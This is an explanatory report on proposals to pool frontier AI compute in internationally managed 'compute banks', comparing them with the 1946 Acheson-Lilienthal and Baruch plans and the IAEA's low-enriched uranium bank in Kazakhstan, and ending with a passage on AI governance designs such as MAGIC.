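# International compute banks: proposals to hold AI data-centre capacity in shared, secured facilities modelled on nuclear fuel banks

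## What is an international compute bank, and what problems is it meant to solve?

An international compute bank would be a pool of AI data-centre capacity that several states manage together and make available to users under agreed rules. The model comes from nuclear policy, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a store of reactor fuel for countries whose suppliers cut them off for political reasons. The IAEA also sends inspectors to check that no state diverts nuclear material to weapons. Compute banks are still only proposals, which range from a small stock of spare computing power for emergencies to an international body that would hold most of the machines companies use to build their most capable AI systems.

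The two ends of that range answer different problems. Both rest on a few facts about the machinery.

### Chips, training runs and weights

"Compute" means computing power, which in AI comes from specialised chips that do an enormous amount of simple arithmetic in parallel. The best-known ones come from the American company Nvidia, whose H100 cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on the industry. Analysts now use the H100 as a standard unit, converting other chips into "H100-equivalents" so they can add them up. A single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven.

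A single chip can do little alone, so developers connect thousands of them into a cluster, which works as a single system and usually sits in one large data centre. Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle, more land than 450 soccer fields and $32 billion.

The chips in such a building do two kinds of work, the first of which is training. An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training repeatedly adjusts them using large amounts of text, images or other data until the model's output becomes useful. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition. The largest run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings produced xAI's Grok 4 and took about 5×10^26 FLOP,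 though newer models may well have taken more. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need almost 16,000 years for that run, and a hundred thousand such chips running without pause would need about two months. So only those who own or rent very large clusters can train frontier models, which are models at or near the highest level of capability at their time.

The second kind of work is running the finished model, often in many copies at once, to answer questions or write code. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that the cost of running a model rises with the number of people who use it, while the cost of training it stays the same however many people benefit. Once training ends, the model's weights are a file that can be copied while the owner keeps the original. Anyone with a copy can run the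 model on suitable chips without repeating the training.

### Why compute is a point of control

People who want to govern AI look at hardware because chips, unlike data, algorithms and trained models, can't be copied easily. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of this argument and lists four useful properties of compute. It is detectable, because large clusters take up a lot of space and power. It is excludable, because an owner can physically keep others away from it. It is also quantifiable, and its supply chain has very few firms at key stages.

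A few companies dominate the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own AI chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them. Three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make most of the fast memory the chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest features onto silicon. Epoch AI counts roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 and attributes over 66% of the computing capacity in use to Nvidia's chips. US export controls have pushed Huawei into a separate manufacturing chain, and it supplied about 6% of the chips in 2025.

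The claim that AI data centres are detectable holds up less well, but it does hold. Epoch AI's researchers keep a public database of major AI data centres, which they assemble from satellite images, permits and public documents. The fact that outsiders can do this is good evidence for the claim. However, Epoch AI estimates that the database covered only 45% of the world's deployed AI capacity in November 2026, and the true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 78%. Much of the rest is surely not hidden, since the researchers deliberately leave out most older and smaller sites, but nobody has a complete list.

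Excluding a country from access to advanced chips is also hard to enforce. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. The range is wide because smuggled chips are hard to count.

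Sastry and colleagues add that some narrow models, such as military ones, could be dangerous while needing little compute, and that better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Controlling compute therefore works best for the largest training runs and less well for smaller ones.

A compute bank of any size would also have to keep paying for new hardware, because its share of world compute would shrink and its chips would become outdated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's institute for AI, estimates that world capacity is 17.1 million H100-equivalents and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a bank that held one per cent of the world's compute and then stopped buying would hold about 0.3 per cent a year later. Epoch AI found that, for leading chip designs of recent years, the typical gap between a chip's release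 and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

### Who holds it

Advocates of shared compute most often start from an estimate by Abecassis and colleagues that about 75% of global AI compute is in the United States, 15% in China and 5% in the European Union. The estimate was published in November 2025 but uses Epoch AI data on large clusters as of May that year. The data are also only a sample, and the blueprint's chart shows about 1.4 million H100-equivalents for the United States, China and the rest of the G7 combined, a small fraction of the Stanford total.

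A newer estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. This estimate tracks chip shipments, while the older one measures known clusters, so the difference between 75% and 72% is not evidence that the American share fell. Both estimates leave less than a quarter of the compute for all other countries combined.

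Most countries have little of the remainder. According to *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less computing power than a single American site, the cluster that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

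Ownership of compute is also concentrated in a few companies. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that customers rent many of the big systems remotely. Chinese firms are the clearest case. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that they get about a fifth of their compute this way. A chip can therefore be in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a firm from a third, so a treaty about compute would have to specify whether it means location, ownership or use.

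### The supply problem

Governments without much compute of their own face two risks, which Abecassis and colleagues call dependency and weakness. A state whose hospitals, ministries and firms rely on American or Chinese AI gives the supplier leverage, because the supplier can raise prices, withhold its best models, copy sensitive data or end the service. A state that avoids this dependency by using less AI may fall behind in productivity, science and military strength, and the gap could widen quickly if the leaders use their models to speed up further AI development.

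US export rules show how such a hold works in practice. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese firms that rent advanced chips abroad. According to ChinaTalk, suppliers need a licence before they send chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the end user is, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment monthly. An American cloud company building in Malaysia can therefore get chips on easier terms than a Malaysian competitor. Officials will decide applications involving Chinese access case by case, and the rule doesn't list factors they must weigh.

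The rule requires a licence rather than imposing a cut-off, and ChinaTalk doubts that Washington will enforce it at all. Even so, five countries that are not the target of the policy now depend on decisions in which they have no say. Some governments have begun to look for a way out of this dependence. In September 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and investment, as GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* reported.

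### The race problem

Another worry is about the countries and companies that have plenty of compute. If several of them compete to build more capable systems, each has a reason to cut short the tests that might reveal a danger, because a rival may not wait. Delay is expensive even without a rival. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay would cost a fairly modest American data centre, of 100 megawatts, more than $500 million over its life. Their estimate is about delays from permits and power lines, not safety tests, but it gives an idea of the pressure against leaving the machines idle for a while.

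The pressure to race is stronger between states. The same paper urges democracies to pull ahead, partly for safety, because authoritarian governments tend to suppress dissent and hide failures, which makes catastrophic accidents more likely in a race they lead. That may be right, but it is also an argument for going faster, and officials in Beijing can presumably find their own argument for China to lead.

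Outsiders can see a data centre's cooling plant and substation in a satellite picture, but not whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or sorting advertisements. Sastry and colleagues list several remedies that stop well short of international ownership, such as compulsory reports from cloud providers, an international register of chips, and ways to monitor what a cluster does without exposing private data. They also discuss multiparty control, under which no single party could start a risky training run on its own. They offer these as illustrations and say they disagree among themselves about which are desirable.

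The case for heavy controls depends mainly on how dangerous the systems are likely to be, so people who think the danger is small will see little reason to accept them. The supply problem is separate, because a government can worry about losing access to AI even if it considers the technology perfectly safe.

### The back-up reserve

The modest form of compute bank addresses the supply problem. An international body keeps spare capacity that a state can draw on if it loses its normal supply. All other compute, public or private, stays where it is.

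Suppose a country of ten million people has a health service that reads scans with an AI model on chips rented from an American cloud company. If the US government refused a licence during a trade dispute and the company closed the account, the health ministry could apply to the compute bank. Once the bank's staff had confirmed that the country met the conditions, the ministry's engineers would load their model onto the bank's machines, possibly on another continent, and the ministry would pay for the time used. Patients would notice a week of disruption at most. When the dispute ended, the ministry would return to a commercial supplier.

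Spare chips could restore the service only because the ministry had the model's weights. If it had instead paid for access to a company's closed model, the company would have kept the weights, and the ministry would have had to fall back on an open model, whose weights anyone can download. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that open models are about three months behind closed ones in certain capabilities and more than six months behind overall.

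A reserve also helps states that fear being cut off more than those that fear being left behind. Running existing models for a few essential services takes a limited number of chips. Training a competitive new model takes a leading cluster, and the blueprint projects that the hardware for such a cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Members of a reserve that large would be building a joint AI laboratory, which is what Abecassis and colleagues recommend.

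### International custody

The far-reaching form, international custody, is meant to address the race problem. An international body would hold or control most or all frontier compute, wherever it came from. Some versions would gather the chips and the models trained on them in a "safe haven", a secured site with special legal status under international supervision.

A laboratory in California, for example, could no longer start a large training run by itself. It would first have to tell the international body how many FLOP the run would take and what the model was for. The body's staff would then release the chips, check that the work matched the declaration, and stop the run if it did not. The researchers would log in from their own offices. After training, the weights would stay at the facility, and the company could not remove them. Customers would send their queries to the model there.

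A compute bank that held only the leading AI laboratories' clusters would leave many chips outside its custody. Most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to those laboratories, according to an analysis that Epoch AI published in May 2026, although their share is growing and may become much larger within a few years. Some of the remaining chips serve small users and could never support a frontier training run. Others are in large clusters that their owners could use for such a run, so an agreement that ignored them would invite the kind of secret project it was meant to prevent.

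A reserve does not address the race, because supplying computing power to health ministries, for example, would not tell its managers what is happening inside a cluster in Tennessee or Inner Mongolia. Custody could make the supply problem worse. A country that can now switch from an American provider to a Chinese one would have only one supplier, and its access would depend on that body's rules and on whoever controls the votes.

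## How do nuclear fuel banks work, and where did the idea come from?

Both forms of compute bank, international custody and a back-up reserve, have a nuclear precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and every plant that could turn it into bomb material, but the proposal failed within a year. The IAEA's current fuel bank is a back-up reserve. It reached its full stock only in December 2019 and holds enough uranium to fill one large reactor.

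All the designs have to deal with the fact that the machines that enrich uranium for power reactors can also enrich it for bombs. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction, and an enrichment plant raises that share. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium (LEU), which is around 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while bombs typically use about 90 per cent. Reactors also create plutonium, the other main bomb material. A country with a complete civil nuclear industry therefore has some of what it needs to make a weapon, whatever it intends.

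### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to find ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses. The American proposal to the commission began with a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. The committee asked five consultants to work out a plan, according to *Negotiating International Control*, an official history from the US Department of Energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity agency, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied its central idea.

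That idea was an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly. Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduces the chapter in which the consultants set out its powers. The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and of thorium, a metal that can also yield bomb material in a reactor. It would do all the mining, run the refineries and keep the stockpiles. It would also own the reactors and separation plants that could produce bomb material, including the existing American ones at Hanford and Oak Ridge. Countries, universities and companies could run small research reactors, and later power reactors, on material leased from the Authority. It would lease out only "denatured" material, altered to make it hard to use in a bomb.

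The consultants chose ownership because they did not trust inspection to work alone. If every country could lawfully mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out what each mine's output was for. Under a monopoly, any mine the Authority did not run would be illegal, so inspectors would only have to find it. The consultants thought a secret programme covering every step from mine to bomb would be too big to hide. They also wanted the Authority's own scientists to do much of the watching during their research, because people who did nothing but inspect would struggle to keep up with the technology.

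The consultants admitted that the plan raised hard questions. Someone would have to compensate mine owners, decide which mines should stay open when the world did not need them all, and choose where to put the plants and stockpiles. The consultants wanted a "strategic balance" between countries, so that none would gain a decisive lead by seizing the plants and stockpiles on its own soil. A government that seized them would reveal its intentions, and the others would have time to respond.

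The United States had the only bombs in 1946, so it had the most to give up. The consultants argued in their chapter on the transition (also in the Atomic Archive collection) that the monopoly couldn't last anyway. They expected the American position to change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Under the consultants' plan, the Authority would first survey and take control of raw materials around the world. The American plants and bombs would follow on a timetable still to be negotiated. In the report, which was public and so available to Soviet officials, the consultants reassured American readers that the facilities would stay in the United States throughout the transition, which would leave the country well placed if the plan broke down.

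### The Baruch Plan and the veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to lead the negotiation. Baruch kept most of the plan but added punishment for violations. Acheson's group had left enforcement out because they did not want to suggest that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

Baruch presented his version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. In the speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he listed offences including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and running a dangerous project without its licence. He wanted penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could block a punishment in the Security Council, so Baruch demanded that no veto protect a country that broke the agreement. He gave time as the reason, estimating that a country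 starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed over whether controls or disarmament should come first. Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the whole control system, including penalties, was working. Foreign surveyors would have been looking for uranium in the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons first and adding enforcement measures afterwards. The United States would then have had to give up its bombs without any way to check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

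The commission backed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Histories disagree slightly about the date, but *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), a newspaper report from the scene, puts the vote on 30 December. The vote settled little because the plan, which would have removed the Soviet Union's veto, still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could use that veto to block it. The Department of Energy history calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947. The Soviet delegation later made a small concession, offering to let the ban and the controls take effect at the same time, but it still rejected the majority's plan, according to a New Zealand parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand.

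Better terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan, to judge by papers from Stalin's own files that historians discuss in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but only within the Security Council system, where his government had a veto. A few weeks earlier, one of his delegation's scientific advisers had warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose any verification. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. He was writing long after the events, but his account fits the files. American officials disagreed among themselves about the veto but never considered concessions on the plan as a whole.

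### Eisenhower's bank

The word "bank" entered the subject with a much smaller proposal, which President Eisenhower made to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed that governments with nuclear stockpiles each give some uranium and fissionable material, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, to a new international agency. Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953) described a "bank of fissionable material" that the agency would store and guard, using methods devised by scientists to prevent surprise seizure. The agency would allocate the material for use in medicine, agriculture and, above all, generating electricity for parts of the world that lacked it.

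Eisenhower presented the small size of the first deposits as an advantage, because governments could make them without first agreeing on a worldwide system of inspection, something Baruch had failed to achieve. Each country would keep the rest of its stockpile.

David Fischer, an official who joined the IAEA at its start, writes in *Looking back* (1987) that the bank's chief purpose was disarmament. Deposits were meant to draw down Soviet and American stocks until neither country had enough material for a surprise knock-out blow. Fischer writes that by 1957 it was clear this would not work. Eisenhower had told the Assembly that the American stockpile of weapons was growing every day, so small voluntary deposits could hardly have shrunk it.

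### The bank in the IAEA's Statute

The agency that Eisenhower proposed was founded in 1957 as the IAEA, and its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, contains detailed rules for a bank. Under Article IX, members may offer as much nuclear material as they choose. They can keep it in their own stores or, if the agency agrees, place it in the agency's depots. When the agency asks, a member must promptly deliver to another member the material it has offered. The supplying member can't insist that the agency keep its material separate from the rest, or choose which project receives it.

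The agency must protect anything it holds against the weather, theft, sabotage and forcible seizure. It must also spread its stores so that no country or region has a large concentration, a rule similar to the strategic balance of 1946. The drafters specified that the agency's "staff" includes guards. The Board of Governors decides how the agency uses the material, and each member has one vote and no veto. The great powers could accept this more easily than Baruch's rule because the Board controlled only what they chose to offer.

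The governments' offers of uranium to the IAEA were mostly promises of future supply. *Supply of Nuclear Materials*, a 1959 article in the agency's bulletin, describes agreements under which the United States would supply uranium containing 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. The three governments would supply it when the agency needed it, at prices tied to their own charges or to the lowest international price.

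Few countries asked the agency for nuclear material. Japan made the first request, for three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor. The agency invited tenders, and Canada provided the uranium free of charge. Time magazine reported that the agency, then two years old, had a staff of 403 and had closed only this one deal.

According to Fischer, a store of uranium would have had few customers because competitive nuclear power was much further off than Eisenhower had imagined and uranium had turned out to be plentiful. He adds that countries that did want nuclear material could get it directly from a supplier, often the United States, without going through the agency. Fischer calls the storage clauses "long-forgotten". The agency turned to technical assistance and, from the 1960s, to safeguards, the inspections and accounting that became its best-known job.

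### Why fuel banks came back

When governments returned to the idea in the 2000s, they had a different worry, that civilian enrichment could lead to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets only five states keep nuclear weapons, and every other member promises not to acquire them and accepts safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A state could therefore build an enrichment plant under inspection, learn how to run it and later use it to make material for weapons. The discovery of Iran's undeclared enrichment work in 2002 heightened this worry.

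In 2005 an expert group convened by Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, set out several ways to reduce the number of countries with their own fuel plants. The options ranged from stronger commercial contracts, through supply guarantees backed by the IAEA, to plants owned jointly by several countries. A fuel bank is in the middle of that range. It doesn't change who owns existing plants, but it is meant to remove one reason countries build new ones, the fear of losing their fuel supply.

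The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, started the project in 2006 with a pledge of $50 million, backed by the investor Warren Buffett. The IAEA's Board authorised the bank in December 2010. The White House fact sheet *International Atomic Energy Agency Low Enriched Uranium Bank* describes the bank's purpose as giving countries an alternative to acquiring their own enrichment capability.

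### How the bank in Kazakhstan works

A small group of donors funded the IAEA fuel bank. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, lists pledges of $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, $49.5 million from the United States, up to €25 million from the European Union and $10 million from the United Arab Emirates. Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan also contributed. The IAEA puts the total at $150 million, enough to set up the bank and run it. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*, the money should cover about 20 years of operation.

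Finding a site for the uranium took longer than raising the funds. Kazakhstan offered to host the bank in July 2011 and reached an agreement with the IAEA in 2015. The bank is at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan, where workers have handled nuclear material for more than 60 years. The IAEA owns and controls the uranium, while the Kazakh authorities are responsible for safety and security under national law.

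The host-state agreement is the part most relevant to designing a facility for AI chips. According to the Arms Control Association (2015), Kazakhstan had to provide a storage building separate from the rest of the plant, and an international convention governs who pays for nuclear damage. The agreement also requires protection against unauthorised removal, sabotage and forcible seizure, in nearly the same words as the Statute of the 1950s.

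Countries that sell nuclear material often keep a right to approve any later transfer. If the bank's uranium had carried such conditions, a government that had cut off a state's fuel supply might also have been able to block the emergency supply. The IAEA's staff therefore insisted that the bank's uranium carry no such conditions, so that the agency could supply any state that met the Board's criteria without asking the seller.

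The bank's location in Kazakhstan is a weakness that the contract couldn't remove. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA had to sign transit agreements with China and Russia to move uranium to and from the site, according to the Central Asian news agency AKIpress (2019). The bank is meant to protect its members from political disruption, yet it depends on both countries to let its shipments through.

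After an open tender, the agency bought the uranium from the Kazakh company Kazatomprom and the French company Orano. The first 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019 and the remaining 28 on 10 December, nine years after the Board's decision. Together they hold 90 tonnes of LEU as uranium hexafluoride, which the IAEA says is typically enough for one full load of a 1,000-megawatt reactor or three routine refuellings.

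To draw on the bank, a state has to meet five conditions, which the IAEA sets out as follows:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to a nuclear power plant.
- The state cannot get LEU on the commercial market, from another government or in any other way.
- The IAEA's latest safeguards report found no diversion of declared nuclear material in the state.
- The Board is not considering any safeguards problem there.
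- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA will also monitor the uranium from the bank.

The director general decides whether a request meets these conditions and keeps the Board informed. The Board approved the rules in advance, so it does not vote on each request during a crisis. It still has indirect influence, because a state is ineligible while the Board is considering a safeguards issue about it.

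A state that qualifies signs a supply agreement and pays before the uranium is shipped. The agency charges the full cost of replacing the uranium, which is roughly the current market price, and uses the money to restock the bank. Staff at Ulba then prepare the cylinders, which go by train to a plant that can make the uranium into fuel. The state must find this plant itself, so the bank would not help a state that could not find a manufacturer for its fuel rods.

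The conditions still apply after the uranium leaves the bank. The buyer may use it only to make fuel for a power reactor and may not use it for any military purpose. The buyer also needs the IAEA's agreement before enriching the uranium further, reprocessing it or passing it on. Safeguards and physical protection rules apply throughout.

No state seems to have tested these arrangements. The plant's operator says nobody has asked for the uranium since the bank was completed, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. Even unused, the bank may make buyers feel safer and give suppliers less reason to cut them off. But there would also be no requests if the ordinary market worked well enough that no one needed a bank. It is also unknown how fast the procedure runs, or whether China and Russia would honour the transit agreements during a real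 dispute.

### The Russian, American and British guarantees

A Russian reserve at Angarsk in Siberia predates the IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan. The IAEA's Board approved Russia's proposal in November 2009, and a year later Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, announced that it had 120 tonnes of LEU in store, a third more than the IAEA's bank holds. Russia supplies the uranium to the IAEA, which passes it on to an eligible member.

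The American reserve, the Assured Fuel Supply, is under even more national control. The Department of Energy made it by diluting surplus weapons uranium, and the US government decides who may buy from it. Both reserves are useful to a country in a dispute with some other state, but less reassuring to one that fears Russia or the United States itself. This is the main argument for a reserve owned by the IAEA. In 2015, The Astana Times reported that the Nuclear Threat Initiative had called the Kazakh bank the first that no individual country controls.

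Britain led a proposal for a guarantee without a stockpile, called the Nuclear Fuel Assurance. The government of a supplier country promises not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts. This costs very little and avoids the problems of storage and transport, but the buyer must rely on a promise from the same government that might want to interrupt the contract.

### The right to enrich

Many developing countries were wary of fuel banks, even though they were the most likely customers. They suspected that countries with enrichment plants would use a voluntary bank's guaranteed supply to argue that no one else needed to enrich, and might later make giving up enrichment a condition of nuclear trade. This would permanently divide the world into countries that make fuel and countries that buy it. The United States gave them some reason for this suspicion by describing the bank as an alternative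 to domestic enrichment.

Article IV never mentions enrichment, so it does not settle whether states have a right to enrich uranium. States that object to restrictions point out that the article covers the "production" of nuclear energy and forbids discrimination. States that favour restrictions answer that the article makes the right conditional on obeying the treaty's ban on acquiring weapons, and that a right to nuclear energy need not include every technology that could produce it.

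The bank's designers met the objection by writing five eligibility conditions that do not require a state to give up enrichment, now or later. The IAEA (2017) stated in a fact sheet that the bank does not affect members' rights to build their own fuel facilities. The agency also presents the bank as a last resort that must not distort the commercial market, so a state can ignore it without losing its ordinary suppliers. The limit on further enrichment applies only to uranium from the bank.

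The bank did not require states to renounce enrichment, which made it acceptable to them but weakened it as a tool against the spread of weapons. A state that wants enrichment for prestige, for industry or as a step towards a bomb loses nothing by going ahead. Iran, whose programme had done much to revive interest in fuel banks, went on enriching uranium while the IAEA was setting up this one. The safeguards conditions would also have excluded Iran as long as its case was before the IAEA Board. Requiring renunciation might have done more to limit enrichment, but it would have given the countries the bank was meant to persuade a strong reason to stay out.

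## What exactly has been proposed for AI?

Most of the proposals for AI are closer in ambition to the 1946 plan than to the fuel bank in Kazakhstan. At least six designs that appeared between 2023 and 2026 would pool AI systems, training runs or chips under an international body, though none is strictly a back-up reserve. The mildest would buy AI services for countries that lack them, and the most drastic would gather most of the world's frontier chips in a few guarded sites.

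"Compute bank" and "safe haven" are descriptions, not names used for any of the six designs. Their designers call them a collaborative, a consortium, a partnership or a pool, but readers can learn little from those labels about how a scheme would work. More useful questions are who would own the chips, who would run them, how much of the world's compute the scheme would cover, whether a country could stay out, who could use the machines, and what a member would lose by breaking the rules.

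### Sharing finished AI systems

The comparison with the fuel bank had appeared in the AI literature by July 2023, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023). The paper, whose eleven authors included some from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, sketched four bodies that governments might want. A commission would assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. A governance organisation would set safety standards and perhaps check that countries followed them. A research project with plenty of compute would work on making AI safe. The Frontier AI Collaborative, the body relevant to compute banks, would give countries access to advanced AI.

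The closest model for the Collaborative is Gavi, a partnership of public and private bodies that negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines on behalf of low-income countries. Member states and development programmes would pool money to buy access to existing AI systems, or to pay for new ones where commercial products were unsuitable. Companies have little reason to build a model that works well in a language with few paying customers, for example, so the Collaborative could commission one. It could also set prices that poorer users can afford, and pay for the training and infrastructure they need to use the technology.

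Ho and colleagues also cite two nuclear precedents, the IAEA's fuel bank and the Atomic Development Authority of 1946, as examples of organisations that "hold and control powerful technologies". Listing them together obscures a large difference, since the Authority would have been a monopoly and the fuel bank is a last resort. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which later summarised the same four models, mentions only Gavi and the fuel bank as precedents for the Collaborative, the access body, and so makes it look more modest than it might be.

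Ho and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, which they call speculative. Membership would reward countries that accepted stricter rules, such as limits on military AI. A neutral coalition with powerful AI of its own might also calm a race between states, because falling behind a rival would matter less to its members. The Collaborative could use its models to repair security holes in power grids and other critical systems, or to check that countries were keeping their agreements.

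A system strong enough for that work would also be dangerous in the wrong hands, and the more widely the Collaborative shared it, the harder it would be to protect the weights from theft. Ho and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that had joined a system of safety rules. The IAEA's bank similarly sells only to states with a clean safeguards record.

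The proposal for the Collaborative does not specify who would own the chips, how much compute it would need or what a member would lose by breaking its terms. The Collaborative might not need any chips, because it could distribute AI systems that run on other people's machines. Leaving this open is a serious gap for a country worried about being cut off. If the US government barred a health ministry from using American AI services, a Collaborative that bought its access from the same American companies would probably face the same ban. The fuel bank avoids this problem because the IAEA already owns the uranium and holds it free of conditions set by the seller.

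Ho and colleagues also doubt that access is the main obstacle for many poor countries, which may lack reliable infrastructure, trained staff and local firms that could build on an AI model. They leave open whether the Collaborative would help these countries more than other development spending would.

### A monopoly on advanced training

Three months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) made a far more drastic proposal in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a single institution with a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely, as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They want control before and during training because they think a system might become dangerous before anyone can test the finished model.

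To create the monopoly, member states would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power, except at MAGIC. They would require cloud companies to refuse jobs above this limit, and they would check one another's enforcement. Companies could still train models below the limit, such as ones that read medical scans or spot fraud, on their own chips or rented ones.

MAGIC would therefore hold only a small part of the world's compute and would rely on member governments to control how everyone else used the rest. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new monitoring within each country, because cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use. That seems too optimistic, because some developers, such as Google and Meta, train models on clusters they own and would be reporting on themselves.

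In the longer term, members would also have to control the hardware. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a directory of advanced chips, backed by export controls on the chips, their designs and the equipment needed to make them. The controls would apply to non-members and to members that broke the rules. A state could refuse to sign the treaty, but it would then lose its supply of chips.

Inside the facility, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They would look for designs that people can understand and keep within known bounds, and would try to match existing abilities before adding new ones. If they could not prove a design safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The scientists would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for revealing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues also want guards,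 biometric locks and computers cut off from the internet. They prefer one site in a neutral location but would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories.

Member states would receive results instead of time on the machines. The first results would probably be scientific discoveries like those made possible by AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. If the researchers later built general systems they judged safe, members could use them and share the profits. Hausenloy and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join the ban while limiting access to the research to as few people as possible, so most members would never enter the laboratory.

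The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved. Ho and colleagues cite research suggesting that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $1 million after four years, and many more organisations could afford it. Each time MAGIC lowered the limit, its monopoly would extend to more projects that had been ordinary commercial work.

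Hausenloy and colleagues say they have not tried to show that governments would agree to their proposal. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans and turn them into a treaty later. MAGIC is perhaps the closest of the designs since 2023 to the Baruch Plan, though Baruch's authority would also have owned the raw material.

### Buying a cluster together

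In mid-2023 many public figures, including the pope and the UN secretary-general, called for an "IAEA for AI", mostly without explaining what it would do. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) tried to fill in the detail with a design for four institutions. The main reason to take part in each is access to advanced chips.

Developers would have to notify their government before a very large training run, protect the model from theft and submit it for testing. If a company refused, its government could stop it from building up a large stock of chips. An International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules and monitor compliance, perhaps one day by inspecting data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also work to spread the technology's benefits. A Secure Chips Agreement would allow exports of the best chips only to countries whose rules the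 agency had certified.

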